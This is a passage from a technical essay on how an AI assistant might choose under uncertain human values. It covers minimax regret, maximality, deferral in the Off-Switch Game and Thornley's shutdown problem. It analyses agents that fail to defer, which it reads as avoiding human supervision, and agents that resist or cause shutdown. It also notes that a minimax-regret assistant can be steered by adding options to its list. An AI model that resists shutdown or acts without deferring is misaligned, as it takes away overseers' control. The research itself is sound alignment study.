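In a task with many steps, the options are policies. As before, a policy's value is a sum of rewards weighted by discounted expected visits. Regan and Boutilier call these weights *visitation frequencies* and write $f(s,a)$ for the frequency of action $a$ in state $s$, so the policy's value is $r \cdot f$. The frequencies must satisfy a set of linear equations, because the expected visits to a state must match the expected arrivals there. Any non-negative frequencies that satisfy these equations correspond to a policy, which takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $f(s,a)$ divided by the total for that state.

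In a *reward-uncertain Markov decision process*, the planner knows how actions lead from state to state, but knows only that the reward function lies in some set $\mathcal{R}$. This set is usually a polytope (a region with flat sides) because the planner's information consists of linear inequalities such as "this reward is between 2 and 5".

A credal set over reward functions fits the same model. Each prior acts like its average reward function, so a credal set with finitely many corners becomes a polytope of average reward functions. (This assumes that the agent can't learn more about the rewards while it acts.)

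The planner's problem is then

$$\min_f \; \max_{g,\, r} \; (r \cdot g - r \cdot f).$$

Regan and Boutilier describe this as a game in which the planner picks a policy $f$, and an adversary responds with the reward function $r$ and rival policy $g$ that give $f$ the largest regret.

The usual way to solve a Markov decision process is to work backwards one step at a time, but this fails for regret because it lets the adversary choose a different reward function at each step. Suppose the assistant has two folders to tidy, and knows only that the owner has specification A or B. If it deletes one folder and keeps the other, it earns 10 out of a possible 20 whichever specification is right, so its regret is 10. An adversary that could switch specifications between folders would make both choices wrong, raising the regret to 20. Deleting both folders also has a maximum regret of 20, so a step-by-step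 calculation would not show the advantage of hedging. An owner's values don't normally change between folders, so the adversary shouldn't be able to change them either.

Regan and Boutilier instead use *constraint generation*. The planner starts with few or no possible responses from the adversary, finds the best policy against those, and then looks for the response that hurts this policy most. It adds that response to the list and repeats. On the shared drive, with $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7 and randomization allowed, the steps might go as follows:

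1. With no responses listed, the planner picks Delete. The adversary's best response is the prior 0.3 and the rival Keep, for a regret of 4.
2. Against that response alone, Keep has no regret, so the planner switches to it. The adversary responds with 0.7 and Delete, again for a regret of 4.
3. Against both responses, the best policy is an even mix, with a regret of 2. The adversary can't find a response that does more damage, so the procedure stops.

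At each round, the planner's regret against the listed responses is a lower bound on the minimax regret, and the adversary's best response gives an upper bound. An ordinary linear program finds the planner's policy. Finding the adversary's response is harder because it involves multiplying two unknowns, $r$ and $g$. Regan and Boutilier use a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every state and action, but this approach is practical only for small problems. An approximation that drops the yes-or-no requirement was much faster, and its error in minimax regret averaged well under 10%.

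*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same linearity to maximize worst-case value when rewards are uncertain. It shows that the best policy can then depend on the starting point, whereas with known rewards there is always one policy that is best from every starting point.

### Asking about the rewards that matter

Regan and Boutilier also used minimax regret to decide what to ask the user. Their program uses *bound queries*, such as "Is the reward for this action in this state at least 5?" The number is the midpoint of the reward's current interval, so either answer halves the interval. People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, so Regan and Boutilier suggest rephrasing each query as a choice between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble.

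They compared two ways of choosing the next query. One asks about the reward with the widest interval. The other, called *current solution*, multiplies the width of each reward's interval by how often the planner's policy or the adversary's rival policy would visit the reward's state and take its action. It then asks about the reward with the largest product, so it doesn't ask about rewards that neither policy would collect. They ran each method with policies chosen by minimax regret and by worst-case value.

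The first test used 20 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. With minimax regret and current-solution queries, maximum regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 queries on average, which proved that the policy was optimal. The policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50 queries. The program learned little about most of the rewards, and the total width of the intervals was still 67.8% of its original value. Asking about the widest interval each time reduced the total width to 15.6% but lowered regret more slowly. Policies chosen by minimax regret also had better worst-case values than policies chosen to maximize worst-case value, because the queries were more useful.

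The second test used a computing system that divides three units of resource between two servers as demand changes. It has 90 states and 10 actions, so there are 900 state-action combinations, each with a reward. Regret was almost zero after 200 queries. On average, the program asked about 106.5 of the 900 combinations, or 12%, while current-solution queries based on worst-case value covered just over 68%.

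These results are good evidence that an assistant can often choose well without learning most of what its user values. They are weaker evidence of how many questions real people would have to answer, because the answers came from a simulated user who never made a mistake and whose true rewards always lay within the initial bounds. Regan and Boutilier also warn that people may confuse how good a state is in itself with how good it is as a route to other states, a problem their queries don't address.

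### Listing every policy that could be best

Oh and Kim (2011), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, note that computing a minimax regret policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large problem. They worked on one part of the calculation, listing every policy that is best for some reward function in the set, and they call these policies *nondominated*. The adversary's rival policy is always on this list, because it is the best policy for the reward function the adversary has chosen. The planner can also limit itself to mixtures of the listed policies.

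Their algorithm divides the set of reward functions into regions, one for each nondominated policy. The drive has two regions, since Keep is best when $p$ is below 0.5 and Delete is best when it is above. Archive has no region. With more unknowns, the regions are polytopes that fit together without gaps, and the algorithm moves through them. It starts with any reward function, finds the best policy for it, and calculates the walls of the region where that policy remains best. It then steps just across each wall and finds the best policy there. The search ends when every wall leads to a region it has already visited.

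The running time of Oh and Kim's algorithm grows in proportion to the number of nondominated policies. The previous algorithm, Regan and Boutilier's πWitness, compared each new candidate with all the policies it had found so far, so it slowed down as the list grew. On randomly generated problems, Oh and Kim's algorithm was orders of magnitude faster.

The list can still be very long. In problems with 64 states and 5 actions, there were about 1,250 nondominated policies on average when the rewards depended on three unknown numbers, and about 10,700 when they depended on four. Oh and Kim therefore tested an approximate version that follows random straight lines through the set of reward functions and collects the policies it encounters. On the problems with four unknown numbers, it came within 1% of the minimax regret in 32.5 seconds, after finding about 840 policies. A version of πWitness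 that stops early took 243 seconds to get within 5%, compared with 26 seconds for Oh and Kim's approximate version, and did not get within 1% in the 20 minutes allowed.

### How far the methods scale

*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finite list of Markov decision processes, which can differ in their rewards and in how actions change the state. The paper considers only policies that assign one action to each state, and proves that the problem is NP-hard even with this restriction. Its program, KAPS, searches by requiring or forbidding one action at a time. It abandons a branch once these restrictions would cause too much regret even if each process had its own policy.

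With five minutes per problem on a laptop, KAPS proved its policy optimal on nine of 13 test problems, compared with three for the only other exact method. One of the nine, a machine-maintenance problem with 501 states and 18 possible sets of costs, took 9 seconds. Restricting policies to definite actions can raise the smallest achievable regret, as it does on the shared drive, from 2 to 2.5.

The maintenance problems also allow a comparison with a single prior. Only the costs are uncertain, so a precise Bayesian who gave the 18 processes equal probability would choose the best policy for their average. In the three sizes that Lutz and colleagues tested, this policy's maximum regret was 580, 220 and 63.3, while the lowest possible values were 555, 203 and 59.9. Its maximum regret was therefore 4% to 9% above the minimum, which is what minimax regret is designed to achieve, and by definition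 it did at least as well on average across the 18 processes. Averaging did much worse on some other test problems, such as one with unreliable taxi passengers, where its maximum regret was nearly three times the minimum. But those problems include uncertainty about how the environment behaves, so a precise Bayesian would not solve them by averaging the processes.

Lutz and colleagues also let the planner prepare several policies in advance and choose between them once it knows which process is real. Preparing two policies instead of one eliminated regret on two of the six kinds of problem and reduced it substantially on the others. A developer who has to test each policy before release might therefore prepare one for owners who want space and one for owners who want records, and have the assistant ask each owner which to use.

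Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, return to working backwards, but let the adversary change the costs and the environment only every $n$ steps. A larger $n$ makes the adversary more realistic and the calculation slower. They claim that the method is exact when the uncertainty at each step is independent of the rest. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, withdraws that claim and describes the method as an approximation. Independence would also be a poor assumption for unknown values, since an owner who wants space in one folder probably wants it in the next.

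For planning tasks, Lazzati and Metelli's robust approach amounts to minimax regret over the rewards that fit the data. They treat the smallest achievable maximum regret as a measure of how uninformative the data are for the task. If this regret is too high, the developer should collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. However, their algorithm only estimates how much better one given policy is than another, and doesn't search for the best policy.

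Some recent work on reward learning uses "regret" for a different quantity. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) bounds cumulative regret, the total loss over the course of learning. A low total doesn't guarantee that any particular choice has low regret.

The exact methods have so far handled problems with at most a few hundred states. An assistant that edits files or writes code faces far more situations than these methods could list, so for now it would have to use approximations without the same guarantees.

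### Options that nobody chooses

An option's maximum regret depends on what else is available, so adding an option can change the choice between the others. Suppose the assistant could also purge the drive, which means deleting the files together with their backups. This would be worth 20 to an owner who wants space and −15 to one who wants records. With $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7, the regrets are now:

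| Option | Regret at *p* = 0.3 | Regret at *p* = 0.7 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Keep | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Archive | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Purge | 11.5 | 0 | 11.5 |

Adding the purge makes the assistant delete the files instead of archiving them, even though it doesn't choose the purge itself, which has by far the largest maximum regret. If it can randomize, the probability of deletion rises from 50% to about 81%. A precise Bayesian would never switch from Archive to Delete for this reason, because the expected value of an option doesn't depend on the alternatives. Anyone who can add options to the list could exploit this sensitivity to added options to steer a minimax regret assistant.

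One reply is that the new option provides a reason for the change. At $p = 0.7$, the purge has an expected value of 9.5, so archiving now falls short of the best option by 5 instead of 2.5. But this penalizes Archive for missing a gain that the assistant itself has judged too risky to pursue.

A better reply is that most added options don't change how the existing ones rank. Regret compares an option only with the best one under each prior, so a new option changes the others' regret only if it is the best under at least one prior. An option such as scrambling the records, which is never best, can't change how the others rank. In a reward-uncertain Markov decision process, the environment also determines which policies are available, so the developer doesn't have to decide which ones to include.

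The developer still has to decide whether to include forbidden actions when calculating regret. For example, an assistant may be forbidden to purge the drive. If it still measures its regret against purging, it deletes the files, but if it considers only permitted actions, it archives them. For planning with constraints, Lazzati and Metelli compare a policy only with others that satisfy the constraints. This seems right for a safety rule, since an assistant shouldn't treat obeying the rule as a loss to make up elsewhere.

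### The unit problem

The dependence on a common unit is harder to avoid. For one owner whose reward function is partly unknown, Regan and Boutilier's gambles offer a natural scale. The developer can set the owner's worst outcome at 0 and best at 10, and ask how the other outcomes compare. For owners with different values, the developer can similarly rescale each specification so that its worst option is worth 0 and its best is worth 10.

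This lets irrelevant options affect the choice again. If the assistant can also scramble the records, the payoffs under B run from −6 to 10. Shrinking that range to 10 units multiplies every difference between those payoffs by 0.625. Delete's maximum regret falls to about 1.4, while Archive's rises to about 3.0, so the assistant deletes the files. Scrambling is never the best option and couldn't have affected the choice directly, but it changed the choice by changing the unit.

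Another reply is to treat the unit as uncertain and include a range of factors. Suppose the developer judges that satisfying a record-keeper matters between one and two times as much as satisfying a space-saver. If A's payoffs stay fixed and B's are multiplied by anything from 1 to 2, the maximum regrets are 11 for Delete, 4 for Keep and 6.35 for Archive, so the assistant keeps the files. If B's payoffs stay fixed instead and A's are multiplied by anything from 0.5 to 1, the maximum regrets are 5.5 for Delete, 4 for Keep and about 3.2 for Archive, so the assistant archives the files.

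The two calculations express the same judgment about the owners, and under any one prior and factor they agree about which option is best. But minimax regret compares the *size* of losses across priors and factors, and those sizes depend on which owner's unit is held fixed. The earlier argument for credal sets relied on an interval of probabilities that was the same whichever unit was held fixed. Minimax regret lacks that advantage, so a developer who uses it has to choose a unit and defend the choice.

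## Leaving options unranked and deferring to a person

Gamma-maximin and minimax regret usually select one option, and their choices depend on comparing amounts of value across specifications. A more modest rule ranks one option above another only when every prior in the credal set supports that ranking. Some pairs of options are then incomparable, so the assistant may be left with several permissible choices, and it can treat this as a reason to ask the owner.

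### Three ways to rule options out

*Interval dominance* rejects an option $a$ if some rival $b$ has a lower expectation above $a$'s upper expectation:

$$\underline{E}(b) > \overline{E}(a).$$

*Maximality*, which Walley favoured, rejects an option $a$ only if a single rival does better under every prior. Levi's rule, *E-admissibility*, keeps $a$ only if it is best or tied for best under at least one prior.

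To separate the three rules, give the assistant a fourth option, which is to delete the files and send the owner a hundred notifications about it. Nobody wants the notifications, so this is worth 1 less than Delete under either specification. With $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7, the rules give these results:

| Option | Value under A, B | Expected value | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
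|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10, 0 | 3 to 7 | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Keep | 0, 10 | 3 to 7 | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Archive | 4.5, 4.5 | 4.5 | keeps | keeps | rejects |
| Delete and notify | 9, −1 | 2 to 6 | keeps | rejects | rejects |

Interval dominance permits the notifications because their upper expectation of 6 is above every option's lower expectation. Maximality rejects them because Delete is better by 1 under every prior. It permits Archive because neither Delete nor Keep is better than Archive under every prior. E-admissibility rejects Archive because, under every prior, the better of Delete and Keep is worth at least 5, which is more than Archive is worth.

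Every E-admissible option is also maximal, because no rival has a higher expected value under the prior that makes it best. Every maximal option also survives interval dominance. Gamma-maximin and minimax regret choose only maximal options, but the option they choose may not be E-admissible, as with Archive.

With a single prior, all three rules keep exactly the options with the highest expected value. With only two options, maximality and E-admissibility agree for any credal set, because an option that doesn't lose under every prior is at least tied for best under one of them. They also agree if the assistant can randomize in any proportion and the credal set is closed and convex. A coin toss between Delete and Keep is worth 5 under every prior, so maximality then rejects Archive, as E-admissibility already does. The minimax theorem generalizes this example. If an option is beaten under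 every prior, even by different options under different priors, some random mix beats it under all of them.

E-admissibility also depends on whether the credal set includes mixtures. In section 1, raising Archive's value to 6 under both specifications made it the best option when $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, but not under A alone or B alone. An assistant using E-admissibility would therefore reject Archive if its set contained only the priors 0.3 and 0.7. Maximality gives the same answer with or without the mixtures, because an option that beats another under the priors at the corners of a credal set also beats it under every mixture of those priors.

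### Units and zeros again

Walley developed maximality and Levi developed E-admissibility, both mainly for uncertainty about facts. Both rules carry over to unknown values more easily than gamma-maximin does, because they compare options under one prior at a time. Adding a constant to every option's payoff under one value hypothesis therefore doesn't change which options they permit, just as it doesn't affect minimax regret.

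Adding a constant to every payoff under one hypothesis can change which options interval dominance rejects, because the rule compares one option's expected payoff under its worst prior with another's under its best. If a developer adds 10 to every payoff under B, Delete is worth exactly 10 and the version with notifications 9, whatever $p$ is. Interval dominance then rejects the version with notifications, although nothing about the owner has changed.

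The choice of unit also causes less trouble. Suppose the developer judges that B's payoffs should count for between one and two times as much as A's. The assistant can rank one option above another only if it is better under every combination of prior and factor. Unlike with minimax regret, the comparisons are then the same whether the developer holds A's unit fixed or B's, because they depend only on which option is better, not by how much.

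The drawback is that fewer options are comparable. If $p$ runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and the factor from 1 to 2, the equivalent probability of A runs from about 0.18 to 0.7. If the factor is unbounded, maximality rejects an option only if a rival is at least as good under both specifications and better under one, which economists call Pareto dominance.

### Is maximality too permissive?

Suppose that $p$ lies between 0.45 and 0.65. Maximality permits both Delete and Keep, since Keep is better at 0.45. Critics compare this to motivated reasoning, because one plausible prior that favours an option is enough to defend it, whatever the other priors favour. Three-quarters of the interval favours Delete, yet the assistant acts as if only the two ends existed. These critics argue that the interval was meant to express that the evidence leans towards A, and that maximality ignores this when the assistant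 decides, leaving it with the same permitted options as a precise Bayesian with even odds.

Part of this objection rests on a misreading of the arithmetic. The ends of the interval matter because the difference between two options is linear in $p$, so an option that is better at both ends is better throughout. The three-quarters figure is a reason to delete only if every part of the interval deserves equal weight. A developer willing to assign those weights has a second-level prior and can act on its average without a credal set.

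The comparison with even odds isn't quite right either. A precise Bayesian at 0.5 is indifferent between Delete and Keep, so a bonus of 0.5 for sending a list of deleted files would make them prefer deleting. Under maximality, the bonus wouldn't decide the choice, because at a probability of 0.45 deleting with a list is worth 5 and keeping is worth 5.5.

The lean towards A also affects how much new evidence the assistant needs to settle on either option. If it applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the set, evidence about 1.23 times as likely under A as under B is enough to make deletion the only permissible choice of the two. To settle on keeping the files, it would need evidence about 1.86 times as likely under B as under A, a difference the interval was meant to express.

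None of this helps an assistant that must act now without further evidence. Critics suggest that defenders might present the rule as a principle of caution, under which the assistant adopts an option only if its worst plausible case beats the best plausible case of every alternative. But this principle, like interval dominance, compares options under different priors, so it would leave even Delete and Delete-with-notifications unranked.

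A supporter of E-admissibility has the opposite complaint, that maximality should not permit Archive when every prior in the set favours something else. This seems a weak reason to forbid it, because the assistant has no single prior to follow, and Archive avoids both the worst expected values and the permanent loss of the records. If the assistant can toss a coin to decide, the two rules agree, but only because both then rule out Archive in favour of a coin toss with an even chance of destroying the files.

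The objection is much weaker when a person is available to ask. If the owner has settled preferences and answers truthfully, a question that carries no penalty is worth 10 under both specifications, so maximality requires the assistant to ask.

People who make mistakes are a harder case. In the Off-Switch Game with stakes of 4, deferring to a person who decides correctly with probability $q$ is better than acting if $q > p$, and better than switching off if $q > 1-p$. If $p$ can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, a robot that uses maximality must defer when $q$ is above 0.7. When $q$ is 0.6, deferring is best if $p$ is 0.5 but acting is best if $p$ is 0.7, so the robot may do either.

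### Learning the person's utility from messages

In the original Off-Switch Game, the robot starts with a belief about how good its action is. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon added the step in which an AI system forms this belief by learning from a person's choices. Their longer paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), extends the analysis. Both papers are about unknown values from the start.

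In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message to another player, who then acts. Here the person has the private information, and the game runs as follows:

1. Chance determines the person's utility function $\nu$ and the random errors in her choices.
2. The person sends a message, which is a record of choices she has made between acts.
3. The AI updates its prior on the message and considers a new act $x$ as an alternative to the status quo $o$. It can carry out $x$, do nothing, or defer.
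4. If the AI defers, the person either allows $x$ or stops it, and she may make a mistake.

The AI's payoff is the person's utility. Its prior is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values of any finite set of acts are jointly normal. Both players know this prior and how error-prone the person is. Benavoli and colleagues consider this model more realistic than that of Wängberg and colleagues, in which an irrational person picks whatever is worst for her and the AI doesn't learn from her preferences.

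Because error-free choices reveal only the order of the acts, the AI's expected values depend partly on the scale that its prior supplies.

Suppose that, after reading the message, the AI believes that $\nu(x) - \nu(o)$ has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The person sees the value of each act with a random error of standard deviation $\sigma$. The paper's formula for the value of deferring, measured from the status quo, simplifies to

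$$G = m\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{k}\right) + \frac{s^2}{k}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{m}{k}\right), \qquad k = \sqrt{s^2 + 2\sigma^2},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution and $\phi$ is its density. Acting is worth $m$ and doing nothing is worth 0, so deferral is optimal if $G$ is at least as large as both.

| | AI is uncertain of the utility | AI is certain of the utility |
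|---|---|---|
| Person makes no errors | Deferral is always optimal | Deferral ties with the better of acting and doing nothing |
| Person makes errors | Deferral is optimal if $G \ge \max(m, 0)$ | Deferral is never optimal, unless the two acts are equally good |

For example, let $m = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$. If $s$ is 2, deferring is worth about 1.26, so the AI defers. If $s$ is 0.5, deferring is worth 0.80, and the AI does better to act. With no uncertainty, the value of deferring falls to 0.76, because the person can only make worse a decision that is correct by the AI's own estimate.

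The result for an AI that is certain of its estimate holds even if the estimate is badly wrong, because a model that outputs one utility function and no measure of doubt has $s = 0$ regardless of its accuracy. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that developers should not estimate utilities with a model that gives only point predictions. They interpret a failure to defer as avoiding human supervision. That is a natural reading of the game, but a real system could act without asking and still not interfere with its off switch.

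The longer paper also considers how the AI should choose which act to propose. It could maximize the expected value of the better of $x$ and $o$, or the expected value of whichever one the person would actually select. A third strategy, which the paper calls "corporate", maximizes the probability that the person accepts. If the person makes no errors and the AI is certain, any improvement, however small, achieves this, so reaching the best act could take many rounds. Benavoli and colleagues point out that companies that charge per use profit from frequent interactions.

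In another model of human error, the person can decline to choose. She says she can't tell two acts apart when their values differ by no more than $\sigma$. Deferring then yields a set containing both values, each reduced by a small penalty $\varepsilon$. Suppose $x$ is worth 5, $o$ is worth 4.5, $\sigma$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. Deferring yields the set {4.8, 4.3}, while choosing $x$ yields 5, so an AI that knows the utilities won't defer. If the values differ by more than $\sigma$, she picks the better act, so deferring is as good as any other option. An AI that is uncertain about the utilities may still do better by deferring, so the conclusions resemble those for random errors.

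### The simulation

Benavoli and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times. In each run, they drew a utility function from a Gaussian process and used it to generate 30 preferences between acts, with errors of $\sigma = 1$. The AI then estimated the utility in four ways and chose whether to act, do nothing or defer.

The first method kept only the most probable utility function, which the paper treats as equivalent to training a neural network with regularization. The second, Laplace's method, put a normal distribution around that function. The third, expectation propagation, fitted a normal distribution by matching averages and variances. The fourth sampled from the exact posterior, which is skewed.

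The single-function version never deferred. This follows from the theorem, so the simulation illustrates the result without independently testing it. The other three versions made similar decisions, with the sampled version coming closest to optimal. The more informative finding is that crude approximations to the posterior were nearly as good as the computationally demanding one. However, the simulated people's utilities were drawn from the kind of process that the AI assumed, and real people's utilities may not be.

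### Several utilities in one person

Until this point the person has had one utility function. The divided owner of the shared drive has two, one for space and one for records, and no settled exchange rate between them. One act $x$ is incomparable with another act $y$ for such a person if, for instance,

$$\nu_1(x) > \nu_1(y) \quad \text{and} \quad \nu_2(y) > \nu_2(x).$$

An AI can learn about both of a person's utilities if the person may select more than one option. In an example from Benavoli and colleagues, acts are numbers from 1 to 9. Offered 2.8 and 6.8, the person selects only 6.8, because both its utilities (9.47 and 3.05) are higher than those of 2.8 (7.25 and 1.79). Offered 5.2 and 6.8, she selects both, because 5.2 (9.1 and 8.88) is slightly worse than 6.8 on the first utility and much better on the second.

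The AI starts with a Gaussian process prior over both utility functions. It treats the selection of one act as evidence that the act is better on both utilities, and the selection of two as evidence of a trade-off. After 100 such choices among 60 acts, the AI recovered the shape of both functions, up to changes of scale that preserve the order of the acts. This is one worked example with error-free simulated choices, but it shows that an AI can represent incomparability and learn it from data.

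Developers usually collect preference data for language models differently. They show an annotator two answers and require her to pick one. Benavoli and colleagues model an annotator who meets this demand by weighing her two utilities, with a weight $w$ that varies a little each time. If $w$ averages $\bar w$ and has a standard deviation of $\tau$, the probability that she picks $x$ over $y$ is approximately

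$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar w\, d_1 + (1-\bar w)\, d_2}{\tau\,|d_1 - d_2|}\right),$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the amounts by which $x$ exceeds $y$ on the two utilities.

Suppose a divided owner puts an average weight of 0.6 on space, with a standard deviation of 0.1. For Delete against Keep, $d_1$ is 10 and $d_2$ is −10, so the formula gives $\Phi(2/2)$, and she picks Delete about 84% of the time. An AI that assumes she has one utility function would count the other 16% of her choices as mistakes, although none of them are. Choosing between Delete and Delete with a list involves no trade-off and $d_1 - d_2$ is zero, so she never reverses herself. Her apparent error rate therefore varies between comparisons, which a model with a single error rate cannot represent.

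This matters for deferral because an AI gains less by deferring to someone it thinks is careless. If the AI is certain of her utility, it never defers to her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude only this, but the formula for $G$ shows that an uncertain AI can also fail to defer when it should. With $m = 1$ and $s = 0.5$, deferring to an error-free person is worth slightly more than acting. If the AI wrongly attributes errors of $\sigma = 1$ to her, it values deferring at only 0.80 and acts on its own.

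They call the current alignment procedure "flawed from the start" because it relies on forced choices. This claim goes further than the theorem, which doesn't show how many comparisons in real datasets involve incomparable answers, and the damage may be small if few do.

### When deferral is only undominated

For a person with two utilities, the payoff of each action is a pair of numbers. Benavoli and colleagues assume that when the AI defers, the person allows $x$ only if it dominates $o$, and otherwise keeps $o$. Their four results closely match the earlier table. If the person makes no errors, no other action dominates deferral, whether or not the AI is certain. If she makes errors, another action always dominates deferral when the AI is certain. When the AI is uncertain, whether another action dominates deferral depends on the case.

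They add that the results hold specifically when one act dominates the other, and the restriction is essential. Suppose the AI thinks two cases are equally likely:

| | Utilities of $x$ | Utilities of $o$ | Person's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 10, 0 | 0, 1 | $o$ |
| Second case | 0, 10 | 1, 0 | $o$ |
| Average | 5, 5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Acting at once is better than deferring according to both utilities, even though the person makes no errors and the AI is uncertain. She keeps the status quo each time because $x$ is slightly worse in one respect, so she passes up a large gain in the other.

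The proof for a single utility relies on her choosing whichever act has the higher value in each case, because the average of those higher values is at least as high as the better act's average. With two utilities, the same argument works only if she gets the higher number on each utility separately. In the first case she would need (10, 1), which neither act provides. If one act always dominates, it provides both higher numbers, and the proof works.

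The result for an error-prone person also needs the restriction. If $x$ is worth (10, 0), $o$ is worth (0, 10), and she allows $x$ half the time, deferring is worth (5, 5). Neither $x$ nor $o$ dominates deferring, but a rule that keeps an action only if it is best on at least one utility would exclude deferring, much as E-admissibility excludes Archive.

Even where these results hold, "undominated" is weaker than "optimal". Suppose the AI knows that a divided owner's two utilities are (10, 0) for deletion and (0, 10) for the status quo. If the AI defers, she keeps the status quo. But neither option dominates the other, so an AI that may take any undominated action may delete the files without deferring. Benavoli and colleagues describe the AI as undecided in such cases and taking no action. A developer who wants it to ask has to add that instruction separately. Benavoli and colleagues also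 expect an AI to defer more often when it has several utilities to estimate, because it will be more uncertain, but they don't prove this.

### Imprecise values and imprecise priors

Representing a person's preferences with several utility functions is different from giving the AI several priors. The AI in these papers allows for a person with incomplete preferences, but it is still a precise Bayesian because it has a single prior, over pairs of utility functions, and updates it by Bayes' rule.

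Benavoli and colleagues defend this combination against the criticism that AI systems should learn with sets of probabilities. They say critics confuse how an AI learns with what it learns about. An AI that learns with precise probabilities could even discover that a person evaluates acts by a lower expectation over a credal set, since a lower expectation is a function of acts, like any other utility. They think the real mistake is assuming that one precise utility function describes a person.

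This is a good reply to the claim that incomplete human preferences force the AI to use a credal set, but it doesn't address the argument for credal sets from missing evidence. Suppose two Gaussian process priors fit the data equally well and both give $m = 1$ with $\sigma = 1$, but one gives $s = 2$ and the other $s = 0.5$. The AI should defer under the first prior and act under the second. A precise Bayesian has to pick a prior, whereas an AI that uses maximality finds the two actions incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of a commonly known prior is unlikely to hold in practice, and they leave the effect of the prior to future work.

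### Hard choices

A person may be unable to rank two options even with all the relevant information. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. Even if he could predict every consequence of both choices, he might not prefer either. Philosophers distinguish this from indifference by supposing that one option is slightly improved. An indifferent student would then choose the improved option. If he still has no preference, the options are incomparable, or "incommensurable" in Wang's terminology.

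Wang argues that current AI agents can't recognise hard choices because they are optimisers. Systems that add up weighted scores always find either a winner or a tie. Systems that list the Pareto-optimal options, those that no other option dominates, avoid that problem but can't tell a hard choice from an easy one. An agent with separate scores for preventing the Holocaust and enjoying a piece of cake would keep both on its list.

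Such lists can still be useful when people make the final decision. Wang describes work by Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers in the United States. They recorded deaths, transport distances and regional differences in access. They then ruled out the dominated policies and left the policy community to choose among the rest.

Language models can write that a choice is hard, but Wang regards this as predicting what a decision-maker would say. An even split in a model's output probabilities does not identify a hard choice either, because ties and ordinary uncertainty produce the same split.

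As a remedy, Wang proposes an ensemble of reward models that weight the objectives slightly differently. The agent prefers one option to another only if every model ranks it higher. For a divided owner, with weights on space from 0.3 to 0.7, some models rank Delete above Keep and others rank Keep above Delete. A bonus of 0.5 for deletion doesn't change that, and all the models rank Delete higher only if the bonus is above 4. The ensemble therefore passes the small-improvement test. Wang presents the remedy as a conceptual proposal and doesn't test whether it is practical.

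The rule is maximality with permissible weights in place of priors. Wang stresses that the interpretation differs from robust optimization, which assumes one correct but unknown set of weights. But the arithmetic is the same, so the AI can't tell from disagreement within the ensemble whether the owner is divided or the AI itself is ignorant. It needs to know which, because a divided owner may have no answer to its questions. The choice-function learner of Benavoli and colleagues comes closer to separating the two, because it models the person's conflicting utilities and separately measures its own uncertainty about them. It is also a counterexample to the strongest form of Wang's claim, because it represents incomparable options without reducing them to one score.

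Wang is less optimistic about collecting the data that such a learner needs. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer it, may have picked arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference only by thinking about the choice. Adding an "incommensurable" button to a survey would help only if respondents could distinguish that state from indifference and uncertainty, and Wang doubts that most could without training. Researchers could instead improve one option slightly and check whether people's choices change. This would separate incomparability from indifference, though someone who is unsure what they want might not change their choice either.

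Wang considers three ways an agent could respond once it has recognised a hard choice: deferring to a person, picking arbitrarily, or resolving the choice by revising its own objectives. Deferral isn't always practical, since a self-driving car can't hand over every difficult trade-off to its passenger. Sartre's student would be revising his objectives if he decided through reflection what sort of person to be. Wang thinks that no known technology lets AI agents do this as people do, and that building it might not be worth the risk, because an agent that can change its objectives could stop sharing its users' objectives.

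### Incomplete preferences and shutdown

Incomplete preferences might also make an AI system easier to switch off, though here the missing preferences are the AI's own. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) proved that an agent with a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed will try to prevent or cause the press accordingly. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference.

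Thornley's proposed solution is an agent that has preferences between outcomes with the same shutdown time but none between outcomes with different shutdown times. Suppose such an assistant will tidy four drives if someone shuts it down at noon and ten if it runs until evening. It prefers tidying five drives by noon to tidying four, and eleven by evening to ten, but has no preference between four by noon and ten by evening.

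An assistant that was indifferent between tidying four drives by noon and ten by evening would prefer eleven by evening to four by noon, so finding one more drive to tidy would give it a reason to avoid the noon shutdown. An assistant with incomplete preferences would still have no preference between four by noon and eleven by evening. If blocking the shutdown button takes as long as tidying one drive, the assistant will have tidied fewer drives at either shutdown time, which gives it a reason not to block the button.

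This last step needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty, namely that the agent avoids an action if an alternative is better for each possible shutdown time. The rule resembles maximality, with shutdown times in place of priors. But if the agent loses nothing by interfering with the button, these preferences give it no reason to leave the button alone. Incomplete preferences, like credal sets, can also expose an agent to losses over a sequence of choices.

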